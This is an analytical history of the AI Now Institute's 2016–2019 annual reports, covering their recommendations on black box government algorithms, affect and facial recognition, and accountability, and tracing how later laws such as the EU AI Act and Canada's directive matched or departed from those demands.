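# The AI Now annual reports of 2016–2019: what they asked for, what came of it, and why the yearly series stopped

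## How the series began: the 2016 symposium and the first two reports

The AI Now Institute is a research organization in New York that studies the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it, and in its early years it was part of New York University (NYU). From 2016 to 2019 it published a broad review each year of AI in workplaces, courts, hospitals and other institutions, with recommendations. These reviews are the "annual reports" discussed here. Much of their material is about automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as who gets benefits, bail or a job.

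Both founders worked in the industry they were writing about. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research group, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016). They kept those jobs while they built AI Now, and critics later raised these ties to the industry.

### The 2016 symposium and report

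AI Now was first the name of a symposium that Crawford and Whittaker chaired in New York on July 7, 2016, on the social and economic implications of AI "in the near-term". Their partners were NYU's Information Law Institute and two offices of the Obama White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Economic Council. The symposium was one of a series of White House workshops on the future of AI. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts received background papers on each topic in advance, met in a closed workshop, and then joined an evening program that was free and open to the public.

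According to CIPR, an information-policy research center whose director took part, "near-term" meant the next five to ten years, and the symposium had four subjects: social inequality, labor, healthcare and ethics. The short horizon reflected a choice to focus on the risks of systems already in use or close to it, whereas public discussion of AI risk, as Whittaker complained the following year, tended to dwell on the distant future. Panelists discussed consent to the use of personal data, the handling of footage from police body cameras, and AI's effect on income disparity. Crawford called the four subjects "the structural issues of the present" and said the underlying question was who would benefit from the systems, who would decide how they worked, and who would face the risks.

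The first report came out of this meeting and was circulating online by late September 2016. It mainly summarizes the experts' discussion, with an overview of the four subjects, the points that emerged from the day, and high-level recommendations to those who make, use, govern or assess AI. Its weight as evidence is limited because it reports what invited experts said in one day and does not study how the systems behave. It does record what a well-connected group, in a meeting where the White House took part, thought worth asking for.

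Two of its requests matter most for the later reports. The first concerned people subject to automated decisions. In the passages that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, AI Now observed that people had no standard process for contesting a wrong characterization or an adverse decision, even when they knew that a system had made one. AI Now proposed a modest remedy, investment in research and technical prototypes that would protect basic rights where AI systems feed into important decisions.

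The other request was more specific. AI Now wanted two US laws changed or clarified so that researchers were clearly allowed to test systems in many domains and by many methods. It warned that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act threatened to limit or prohibit the research needed to measure fairness and bias. One way to do this research is an algorithmic audit, in which a system's maker or outsiders test its behavior or records against a standard. For example, outsiders who want to know whether a job site treats men and women alike might create pairs of fictitious applicants who differ only in sex and compare what the site shows each of them. The site's terms of use will usually forbid false accounts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, penalizes "unauthorized" access to a computer, so the audit may be a crime if breaching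 the terms makes access unauthorized. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act raises a similar problem for anyone who wants to look inside the software, because it forbids breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software.

### The 2017 report

A second symposium followed on July 10, 2017 (Computing Community Consortium, *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017*, 2017). The accompanying report, published on October 18, differed from the first in its sources and themes. In *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), including Crawford and Whittaker, still thanked the symposium's experts, but they based the text on scholarly literature and reporting from the previous twelve months, with well over a hundred footnotes. Healthcare and inequality were no longer separate themes, and the four themes became labor and automation, bias and inclusion,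 rights and liberties, and ethics and governance.

On labor, Campolo and colleagues began with the familiar question of how many jobs machines would take. The McKinsey Global Institute had estimated that about a third of activities could be automated in 60 percent of occupations. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had attributed the loss of between 360,000 and 670,000 US jobs from 1990 to 2007 to robots. But Campolo and colleagues thought the neglected problem was power at work, and their main case was Uber. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see the destination. This let the company promise passengers a car almost at once, but drivers bore the risk of short, unprofitable trips. When Uber needed more cars on the road, it also sent drivers messages saying they were close to an earnings target. Because the company designs the platform and can change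 it at will, it settles conflicts of interest in its own favor without bargaining.

The treatment of bias covered both the data and the people who build the systems, two subjects that are often discussed separately. A language system trained on internet writing from the 1990s might associate "female" with "receptionist", and an employer who used it in hiring could reinforce that pattern without knowing it. The people designing such systems tended to be male, highly educated and very well paid. Campolo and colleagues doubted that a one-time technical fix could deal with biases that have long histories in education, medicine or criminal justice.

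The section on rights and liberties describes how IBM helped South Africa's apartheid government classify the population by race from 1967 to 1983, in a registry called the Book of Life. The registry was full of technical faults and the government eventually abandoned it, but officials had used it to move people out of their homes and into segregated neighborhoods. Campolo and colleagues conclude that a system can do political harm without working well, so better accuracy cannot be the whole answer. They also give contemporary examples, including the case-management platform that Palantir, a data-analysis company, was building for US immigration enforcement. The last theme, ethics and governance, covers autonomous weapons and the growing number of ethical codes for AI, which they thought weak because the codes relied on voluntary cooperation for enforcement.

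The report leaves all of these questions open, but it begins with ten recommendations in a single list. The addressees below are inferred from the text.

| Addressee | No. | What the recommendation asks |
|---|---|---|
| Public agencies | 1 | Stop using black box systems in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare, education and similar domains |
| Companies | 2 | Test systems for bias and error before release, and publish the methods and results |
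| Companies | 3 | Keep monitoring systems after release, across different contexts and communities |
| Companies, universities, conferences | 8 | Release data on the participation of women, minorities and other marginalized groups in AI work |
| Companies | 9 | Hire experts from beyond computer science and engineering, and give them decision-making power |
| Companies and the wider field | 10 | Back ethical codes with strong oversight and accountability |
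| Researchers and policymakers | 4 | Study AI in hiring, management and the monitoring of workers |
| Researchers and standard-setters | 5 | Develop standards for tracking where training datasets come from and how people use them |
| Researchers | 6 | Take research on bias beyond a narrowly technical approach |
| Researchers and standard-setters | 7 | Create strong standards for auditing systems in actual use |

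The 2017 report does not repeat the 2016 request about the two federal laws. Its seventh recommendation still addresses outside testing by calling for audit standards, but it does not mention the legal exposure of the people who conduct audits.

### The case against black box systems

The first recommendation was the only one to call for an end to a practice. Campolo and colleagues wrote that core public agencies "should no longer use" black box systems, meaning those whose workings neither the people they affect nor outside reviewers can examine. The recommendation covers pre-trained models that nobody has reviewed or validated, systems licensed from vendors, and processes that an agency has built for itself.

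They gave due process as the reason. The US Constitution forbids government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which in practice means that the person should learn of the decision and the reasons for it and have a fair chance to contest it. This applies when a court sets bail or an office ends a benefit. If a score from a black box system decides the matter, or weighs heavily in it, the person has no reasons to respond to. They cannot show that an entry in the data was false or that the system gave weight to something irrelevant, and neither can a reviewing judge. The hearing may still take place, but it has little to examine. *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*, the AI Now Institute's excerpt from a Wired article, quotes Crawford on the principle: "We should have equivalent due-process protections for algorithmic decisions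 as for human decisions."

One objection is that the systems may decide better than people do. Campolo and colleagues reported the best evidence for this, a study in which Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and their co-authors showed that judges could jail fewer defendants before trial by using a machine-learning algorithm, because it predicted future crime more accurately. Greater average accuracy is a benefit, but it doesn't let defendants find out whether their own scores are wrong. Human judges' reasoning is also hard to inspect, so the law makes them hear argument, give reasons and submit to appeal. "Equivalent" protection would require something comparable when software contributes to the decision.

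The accuracy of a risk score is also hard to establish. Checking it requires comparing the score with what people went on to do, but only those whom judges release have the opportunity to reoffend. The data therefore lacks outcomes for people held in jail, and the release decisions being evaluated affect the data used to evaluate them.

Richard Berk and other researchers had argued that accuracy and fairness conflict wherever the underlying rates differ between groups. For example, a tool might score two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would reoffend. In each group, it flags 80 percent of future reoffenders and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 would reoffend, and 32 in the second, of whom only 16 would. The error rates are identical, yet a "high risk" label is right four times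 in five for the first group and half the time for the second. Adjusting the tool until the label means the same thing in both groups would make the error rates differ. Someone has to choose between these options, based on a value judgment about how society should treat people. If the tool is a black box, its vendor can make that choice without the public learning that there was one.

Secrecy about automated systems often stems from commercial interests. Campolo and colleagues cited Rebecca Wexler's finding that courts were accepting trade-secret claims that kept criminal defendants from asserting their rights at trial. Crawford thought agencies could disclose how systems work and perform without publishing the code. The report also discusses algorithmic impact assessments, though they are not among its ten recommendations. In such an assessment, an agency conducts a public review of an automated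 system's likely effects before adopting it. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had argued that requiring these assessments would force builders and buyers of systems to state their value choices in advance.

The recommendation tells agencies to stop using black-box systems, then adds that "at a minimum" the systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review. The two parts are consistent if agencies may keep using systems they open to scrutiny, since a system that outsiders can properly examine is no longer a black box. In the press release, the AI Now Institute (2017) called on agencies to cease "immediately", while Whittaker made the moratorium conditional, saying they should stop "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness". By the institute's own account, though, standardized methods for such testing did not yet exist, and the seventh recommendation called for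 audit standards to be created. An agency that followed the first recommendation in October 2017 would have had to stop without knowing what would allow it to start again.

### Launch and first reception

The second report came out a month before the institute's official launch at NYU, set for November 2017, so AI Now had held two symposiums and published two reports before it formally opened. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation supported the report. The new institute's research program kept three of the report's four themes and replaced ethics and governance with safety and critical infrastructure.

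Journalists focused on the first recommendation. Wired's article was about ending black box algorithms in government. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* (2017) compared the systems to a monarchy that taxed its colonies without showing the receipts. The Guardian's *Computer Says No* (Sample, 2017) reported that AI Now had urged public agencies to ban black box AI.

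The coverage brought the idea to a wide audience but also narrowed it. Nextgov described the report as largely about deep learning, in which millions of small computations produce a result that even the system's designers struggle to explain. Campolo and colleagues had defined AI much more broadly, from early rule-based systems to deep neural networks, and they objected to any system closed to scrutiny. That would include a simple points-based formula that a vendor keeps as a trade secret, even if an engineer at the company could easily explain the arithmetic.

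## The 2018 and 2019 reports: from oversight to bans

The third annual report, published in December 2018, was the first organized around a single idea. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, asked who is responsible when an AI system harms someone, and found few answers. They described an "accountability gap" between the people who develop and profit from AI and those most likely to suffer when it goes wrong. They blamed too little regulation, a concentrated industry, weak governance inside the companies, and the imbalance of power between companies and the public. They also thought engineers were culturally remote from many of the people their systems affect. Outsiders could rarely inspect the data, models or business decisions behind a product, and companies rushing to launch left the social consequences to their policy and legal departments.

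Much of the evidence came from the year's scandals. Cambridge Analytica had tried to manipulate elections using social media data. Technology workers protested after learning that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a US military drone surveillance program. Leaked documents showed that IBM's Watson had recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned AI more than 30 times in testimony to Congress, presenting it as the solution to his company's problems.

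These failures have little in common, and the accountability gap best explains those in which a public agency acted through software. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had modified its risk assessment algorithm so that it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody. In Britain, a voice recognition system meant to detect immigration fraud led the authorities to cancel thousands of visas and deport people in error. In Arkansas, a nurse had assessed Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, as needing 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state's assessor used a proprietary algorithm to calculate her hours instead. The 2017 report had told agencies to stop using black box systems of this kind.

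### Ten demands, mostly for oversight

The first of the ten recommendations was that governments should give existing agencies more power to audit and monitor AI in their own fields. Whittaker and colleagues doubted that a national AI safety body could do the job, because health, welfare and criminal justice each have their own hazards, history and law, and a general regulator would struggle to master them all. They pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulate aircraft and cars, as models.

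The weakness of this plan is that some products are used in many sectors. Police forces, shops and schools can all buy the same face-scanning software, and no single sector's agency covers all three. The report implicitly concedes this in its second recommendation, which calls for national laws on facial recognition and affect recognition wherever they are used. Its first recommendation had said that regulation should focus on the application, not the technology.

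The demand about secrecy was more practical than its 2017 predecessor because it gave agencies something to do when they had the most leverage. Vendors selling to government were to waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents a full audit, and agencies were to insist on the waiver before signing. Other recommendations called for ordinary employees on companies' boards of directors and protection for staff who organize, blow the whistle or refuse to work on a project.

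### The 2019 report and the credit for resistance

*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) focused less on the gap than on the people trying to close it. It described tenants who opposed facial recognition in their housing, and activists and students who protested against technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. Its summary, reprinted with permission as the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019), credited community groups, workers, journalists and researchers with most of the pressure on companies and governments to set limits on AI, and corporate ethics statements with none.

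The part of this claim about ethical commitments has some support. The 2018 report had cited studies in which such commitments made little measurable difference to software development unless companies tied them to accountability and workplace practice. It is harder to establish that public pressure changed what companies did. A chronicle can show that a protest came before a company changed course, but the company may also have feared a lawsuit or a new law. The institute also gave credit to researchers, so it was partly judging its own side. It claimed only modest results, since according to the same summary, governments were adopting AI for surveillance faster than anyone was regulating it.

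The two lists of recommendations overlap less than one might expect, given that the reports came out a year apart and share nine authors. The numbers in the table are the recommendation numbers.

| Subject | December 2018 | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Affect recognition | Regulate stringently (2) | Ban in important decisions (1) |
| Facial recognition and biometrics | Regulate stringently; let communities refuse it (2) | Halt in sensitive settings for now (2); pass state biometric privacy laws (8) |
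| Regulators | Strengthen sector-specific agencies (1) | No counterpart |
| Company governance | Put employees on boards; allow outside audits (3) | No counterpart |
| Trade secrecy | Waive it for public-sector systems (4) | No counterpart |
| Advertising | Enforce truth-in-advertising laws (6) | No counterpart |
| Technology workers | Protect objectors, organizers and whistleblowers (5) | Let them know what they are building and contest it (7) |
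| Discrimination in the industry | Change workplaces as well as hiring (7) | End pay gaps and the two-tier workforce (3) |
| Origins of data and models | Account for the whole supply chain (8) | Document models and data (11) |
| Redress and organizing | Fund litigation, labor organizing and community participation (9) | Let workers contest AI management, with unions' help (6) |
| Research and teaching | Broaden university AI programs (10) | Take bias research beyond technical fixes (4) |
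| Climate | Count energy use in the supply chain (8) | Mandate disclosure (5); widen impact assessments (10) |
| Joint public and private surveillance | No separate demand | Regulate it (9) |
| Health data | No separate demand | Require informed consent (12) |

### Affect recognition: from regulation to a ban

Affect recognition is software said to infer emotion, personality or other inner states, usually from the face. Both reports call it a subclass of facial recognition, which identifies or verifies a person from an image of the face. The tasks are different, though, and a system that identifies people very accurately may still be unable to tell how they feel.

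In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues described a pilot at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota. A webcam watched students in class, software based on Microsoft's tools predicted their emotional states, and the teacher saw an overview and could adjust the lesson. Whittaker and colleagues found no evidence that the university had told the students. They objected that AI researchers had built on the psychologist Paul Ekman's work as if it were settled science. Ekman had proposed a small set of universal emotions that anyone can read in the face. They also objected on political grounds, comparing the practice to physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading character from facial features, and worrying about making a machine the judge of what a person really feels.

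That year's report asked for "stringent regulation", meaning national laws with strong oversight, clear limits, transparency and a right for communities to refuse these systems. The body of the report was already harsher than this numbered recommendation. It called for severe restrictions on use and said policymakers should not fund deployment in public spaces.

The first recommendation in the 2019 report was devoted to affect recognition. The AI Now Institute now wanted regulators to ban it in important decisions, such as whom to hire, what to charge for insurance, how much pain a patient is in and how well a student is doing. It also wanted companies to stop deploying the technology in the meantime. The proposed ban was a bright-line rule, which forbids a practice outright instead of weighing each case. A vendor might have satisfied a regulator under the 2018 proposal with audits and consent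 forms, but these would not exempt software used in job interviews from the 2019 ban. Someone would still have to decide which decisions count as important. For example, Affectiva, an emotion-measurement company, was offering to monitor drivers' emotions for safety, and it is unclear whether the ban would cover that.

The 2019 demand was stricter than the 2018 one, but its wording about the science was milder. The 2018 summary used the phrase "debunked pseudoscience", while the 2019 recommendation called the foundations "contested". The summary printed with the 2019 recommendation still said that the technique had no sound scientific basis.

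The 2019 report called for a moratorium on facial recognition rather than a ban. Governments and businesses were to stop using it in policing, schools, employment and similar settings until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate regulations were in place. These conditions are vague, but they indicate when the moratorium could end, which the 2017 demand about black box systems had not done clearly.

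The earlier case for restricting facial recognition rested partly on a test of Amazon's Rekognition by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and researchers at Berkeley. They compared photos of members of Congress with 25,000 photos of people who had been arrested, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Whittaker and colleagues gave the error rate as nearly 40 percent for non-white members and 5 percent for white members. The 40 percent figure cannot be right, because Congress has 535 members and about a fifth were not white, so that rate would have produced more than 40 false matches among non-white members alone. It is almost certainly the share of the 28 false matches that involved non-white members. If so, the error rates were roughly 10 percent and 4 percent, a much smaller disparity but still a serious one.

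### What a face can show about an emotion

The fullest scientific case against affect recognition appeared in July 2019, between the two reports. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a distinctive facial configuration from which others can recognize them. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The five authors came from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, and two of them noted that their earlier work had assumed the common view.

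Software that labels a scowling person angry is reasoning backwards, from the movement to its cause. It needs the probability that someone is angry given that they are scowling. Most experiments measure the opposite, the probability that someone scowls given that they are angry. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for the backward step:

- Reliability: people usually make the expected face when they have the emotion.
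- Specificity: they seldom make it otherwise.
- Generalizability: the pattern holds across studies, situations and cultures.
- Validity: independent evidence shows that the person really is in that emotional state.

They adapted cutoffs from earlier research for the first two conditions, counting rates of 70 to 90 percent as strong support, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak.

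The largest synthesis they cite, by Duran and Fernández-Dols, covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. In a typical experiment, researchers show participants something meant to provoke an emotion, check how they feel, and record their facial movements. The average correlation between the expected facial configuration and the emotion was 0.31, ranging from 0.06 to 0.45 across emotions. The expected configuration appeared in only 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35 percent for any one emotion. People make these faces more often than chance would predict, but the evidence that they do so reliably is weak.

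Less is known about specificity, because most studies do not report how often the expression appears without the emotion. A made-up example shows why that rate matters. Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments in job interviews, and the candidate is angry in 100 of them. Barrett puts the rate of scowling in anger at about 25 percent, which gives 25 angry scowls. If candidates also scowl in 5 percent of the other 900 moments, perhaps because they are concentrating, that adds 45 more. A program that treats every scowl as anger would be wrong about 45 of the 70 scowls and miss 75 of the 100 angry moments.

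For decades the common view looked stronger than this, partly because of how researchers tested it. They often showed people posed photographs and a short list of emotion words, and most people matched a scowl to "anger". Agreement fell when people could use their own words. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania called scowling faces angry 65 percent of the time, but they often applied the same word to frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces. A program trained on labels from such photographs would learn what people call a posed face, which may have little to do with what the person in the picture felt.

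Software also has to detect a facial movement before it can interpret it. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agreed with expert human coders more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed images. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, accuracy was below 83 percent. Detection may well have improved since, but better detection would not make the movement a more reliable sign of the emotion.

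The best objection is that some participants in the experiments may never have been angry, in which case the low rate of scowling partly reflects failed experiments. There is no objective test for anger, so researchers rely on what participants report or on what they expect a film clip to provoke. Barrett and colleagues accept that conclusions in this field are only as sound as the judgment that an emotion was present. But a company selling the software still needs positive evidence that its inferences are right, and this uncertainty doesn't provide it.

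Researchers have kept arguing. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Barrett and collaborators studied photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity. MindBlog's *Variability, not stereotypical expressions, in facial portraying of emotional states* (2021) noted that Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with another new method. A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, observes that both camps have visited remote societies, used different methods and come back convinced that they were right. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori's *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*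 (2023) still described the conclusions as debated. "Contested" was therefore the more accurate word in the 2019 report.

The scientific dispute is enough to justify keeping the software out of hiring while it lasts, but not to justify a permanent ban, because a system that also used voice, posture and context might one day pass the four tests. A permanent ban has to rest on the political objection that employers and insurers should not be reading people's feelings at all, and more accurate software would make that intrusion worse.

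### The annual report as a form

By 2019 the series regularly included a public symposium for researchers, organizers and officials, followed by a review of the year. More than 1,000 people registered for the 2018 symposium. According to the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019), Crawford and Whittaker opened the 2019 symposium with a short talk on the year's opposition under five themes, from facial recognition to climate. The written report added a survey of recent research and a numbered list of demands. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018), an announcement to a mailing list of internet researchers, addressed the demands to governments, researchers and industry practitioners.

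| Report | Size and authorship | Themes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Summary of an expert symposium, with high-level recommendations | Social inequality, labor, healthcare, ethics |
| October 2017 | 4 authors, 10 recommendations | Labor and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, ethics and governance |
| December 2018 | 10 authors, 10 recommendations, 43 pages before the notes | The accountability gap, surveillance, government decision systems, testing on the public, limits of technical fixes |
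| December 2019 | 16 authors, 12 recommendations, 100 pages | Organized opposition, power at work, regulation, race and gender, climate and health |

The form suited the press and people who needed something to cite. Whittaker cited the 2018 report in testimony to the House science committee. The Next Web greeted the 2019 report with "Welcome to 1984" and set out its recommendations.

### Objections to the format

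No policy institute or journal appears to have examined the annual reports as a genre, and the little published criticism of the format comes mostly from personal blogs. The case against the format therefore has to draw mainly on the reports themselves.

The two reports dwell on harms and give little space to benefits. The 2017 report at least described the study in which an algorithm could have let judges jail fewer people. The 2018 report presents the benefits of government systems mostly as claims about efficiency and cost that agencies make when they buy them. A fair reply is that vendors already advertise the benefits, and that an agency should test a system and let people appeal its decisions however useful it is. That reply supports audits and disclosure better than it supports a moratorium, which gives up whatever good the technology does. The loss may be small for affect recognition,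 but facial recognition can identify people, so the case for halting it should include an estimate of the benefits lost.

The American focus is easier to defend. Whittaker and colleagues acknowledged it, explaining that the institute and its expertise were based in the United States, as were several of the largest AI companies. They also covered surveillance in China and Venezuela, and the 2019 report discussed biometric identity projects in Asia, Africa and Latin America. But the remedies were less useful abroad than the examples. A legislator in Kenya could learn from the account of the harms but would get little from advice to copy an Illinois privacy law.

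The most damaging objection is that the reports made many unranked demands and nobody scored them the following year. This is largely true. The three reports from 2017 to 2019 made 32 recommendations, which were numbered but had no stated order of priority. The 2018 report has no chapter on what became of the 2017 demands, and neither later list includes an assessment of the one before it. The clearest link between years is the 2019 recommendation on affect recognition, which explicitly builds on the 2018 one. Other demands were dropped without explanation. The call to end black box systems, the most prominent demand of 2017, became a request for trade-secrecy waivers in 2018 and had no direct successor in 2019. The plan for sector-specific regulators appeared in only one report. Readers could not tell whether the institute had won these points, lost them or changed its mind.

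In the institute's defense, laws take longer than a year, so an annual scorecard would have shown most demands as not yet met. New events also justified new demands, and a long list lets each addressee find the items that apply to it. But a short note on each old demand would have taken little work, and it would have held governments and companies to account in the way the 2018 report called for.

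The 2018 report disclosed on its title page that the founders had jobs at Google and Microsoft, two of the companies under review. It criticized Google over Project Maven and discussed the use of Microsoft's emotion tools on students, so any influence from those jobs would more likely show in what the report left out. It named a highly concentrated industry as one cause of the accountability gap, yet none of its ten recommendations proposed breaking up large companies or limiting their mergers. The 2019 list did not either, although it cited the industry's concentration as a reason for climate disclosure. Nothing shows that the founders' jobs explain the omission, which may only reflect the interests of a team that worked mainly on rights, labor and bias.

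## What became of the main recommendations

AI Now never published a tally of what became of its demands. The table gives the status of nine of them as of December 2026. "Partly adopted" means that some governments or companies did all or part of what AI Now asked. "Ignored" includes cases where governments chose a different course. A match between a demand and a later law does not show that AI Now caused the law.

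| Demand | Year | Score | Closest match or clearest departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No black box systems in core public agencies | 2017 | Partly adopted | Canada's 2019 directive; US federal memoranda of 2024 and 2025 |
| Published trials before release | 2017 | Partly adopted | European testing duty, delayed to December 2027 |
| Standards for tracking training datasets | 2017 | Partly adopted | European and Californian disclosure rules |
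| Sector agencies instead of a national AI body | 2018 | Ignored | Europe's cross-sector law; British and US AI institutes |
| Waiver of trade secrecy in the public sector | 2018 | Partly adopted | Idaho's 2019 law on bail software |
| Protection for whistleblowers and objectors | 2018 | Partly adopted | California's SB 53 |
| Truth-in-advertising enforcement | 2018 | Adopted | Federal Trade Commission cases since 2024 |
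| Ban on affect recognition in important decisions | 2019 | Partly adopted | European ban in workplaces and education |
| Halt to facial recognition in sensitive uses | 2019 | Partly adopted, with reversals | US city bans, some later loosened; European limits on police |

Seven of the nine recommendations count as partly adopted, but the resulting measures differ greatly in scope. The European Union's ban on emotion-recognition software at work applies to employers in 27 countries, while Idaho's rule on trade secrets covers only one kind of software in that state's courts.

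### Affect recognition

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in most sectors, contains the closest match to AI Now's first demand of 2019. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 5 forbids selling or using AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. Two days later the European Commission approved non-binding draft guidelines on applying it, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

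The AI Now Institute had given four examples of important decisions, and the EU ban covers two of them, hiring and student performance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the guidelines extend the ban to recruitment and to school and university admissions. The ban does not cover insurance, where emotion software counts as "high-risk", a category that the Act permits if the maker tests, documents and monitors the system. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Pain assessment is not covered either, because the Act treats pain as a physical state and exempts medical uses.

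Whether the ban applies also depends on whose emotions the software reads, and from what data. A shop may use emotion software to look for suspicious customers, but it must make sure the system does not track staff who pass the same cameras. Software that infers emotion from written text is outside the ban, which covers only biometric data such as faces and voices. The safety exception is narrow under the guidelines, so an employer cannot use it to justify monitoring for fraud or burnout. The Future of Privacy Forum found it unclear whether the ban reaches a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer the speakers' emotions.

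Two companies had withdrawn products before the EU acted. HireVue sold video-interview software to more than 700 employers, and facial expressions made up 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score, according to *In re HireVue* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. HireVue dropped the facial analysis in March 2020 but announced this only in January 2021. In *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, published by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the company said its analysis of candidates' words had improved so much that the video no longer added much. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, also thought the feature "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". HireVue kept analyzing speech, with pauses and tone as small factors, so how candidates spoke could still affect their results.

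Microsoft's tools had powered the classroom pilot that AI Now criticized in 2018. In June 2022, the company stopped offering new customers the emotion feature of its Azure Face cloud service and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cited privacy, the lack of agreement on what emotions are, and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across regions and groups of people. Microsoft kept the capability for some accessibility uses. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the retirement applied only to Azure Face, and that Microsoft had promised only to analyze its other emotion systems carefully. Neither company's decision bound its competitors, so the EU law matters more for the score.

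### Black box systems in government

Six months after telling agencies to stop using black box systems, AI Now published a procedure that they could follow instead. Its algorithmic impact assessment framework of April 2018 had five parts:

- The agency assesses a system's likely effects, including bias, before acquiring it.
- Outside researchers get a way to examine the system, both at the start and over time.
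- The agency publishes its assessments and a list of the systems it has or wants.
- The public can comment and ask questions.
- People can challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

Whittaker told the House science committee that the framework borrowed from existing assessments in environmental protection, human rights and privacy (*Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, 2019). She stressed that the review should come before the agency commits itself. Once an agency has signed a contract and retrained its staff, it has a strong reason to defend the software against public criticism.

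New York City was an early test of how much agencies would reveal. In December 2017 its council passed a law creating a task force on the city's automated decision systems, and Whittaker became a member. The original bill would have made agencies publish source code, but under the final version the task force could only make recommendations and could not force agencies to hand over information. Members never received a full list of the systems in use, so their official report of November 2019 gave general advice about systems they had mostly been unable to examine.

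On December 4, 2019, the AI Now Institute published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" that criticized the process and made alternative recommendations. The city's experience supports the framework's demand for a public list, since nobody can assess a system without knowing it exists. A 2022 city law partly met this demand by requiring agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use.

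Canada went further with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and applied to most federal departments from April 2020. A department fills in a questionnaire about a planned system and publishes the result, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at higher levels must meet stricter requirements, including peer review and, at the top two levels, a final decision by a human. The directive and AI Now's framework both require an assessment before use, but the directive has no public comment stage, and the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire itself. Whittaker therefore overstated the match when she told Congress that Canada had adopted AI Now's framework.

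In the United States, the closest federal equivalent was a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024. Agencies had until that December to assess, test and monitor any AI they used that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025. The new version still required testing, impact assessments and appeals for "high-impact" AI, and agencies still had to stop using systems that did not comply. But it gave them another year and dropped the explicit duty to look for discrimination. Under both versions, senior officials could waive the requirements.

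These memoranda do not cover states and cities, which run most of the services that worried Campolo and colleagues, such as schools, policing and bail. Neither would have stopped Arkansas from using its home-care algorithm. A lawsuit can expose a system like this, but only after it has hurt people. Whittaker testified that an error in the algorithm left many patients with too little care, and that the harm might have continued if Legal Aid of Arkansas had not sued and then audited the algorithm.

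The EU's high-risk rules cover many systems in welfare, education and policing, at every level of government. Cooley gives August 2, 2030 as the deadline for systems meant for public authorities, almost 13 years after AI Now asked agencies to stop.

### A national AI body

In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues favored existing sector agencies over a national AI safety body. Britain and the United States nevertheless announced national AI safety institutes in November 2023. The European Commission decided in January 2024 to establish a central AI Office, and the AI Act then created a single set of rules for high-risk AI in many sectors.

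The two institutes, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly test advanced general-purpose models. Neither can license or ban a product, so they are not quite what the 2018 report warned against. General-purpose models are also the best argument for a central body, because the same model might summarize a patient's records, screen job applicants and write software, and its maker settles much of its behavior before any hospital or employer buys it. If only sector agencies were responsible, each would have to repeat much of the same testing. Few products worked this way in 2018, so the report's advice was more reasonable then than it is now.

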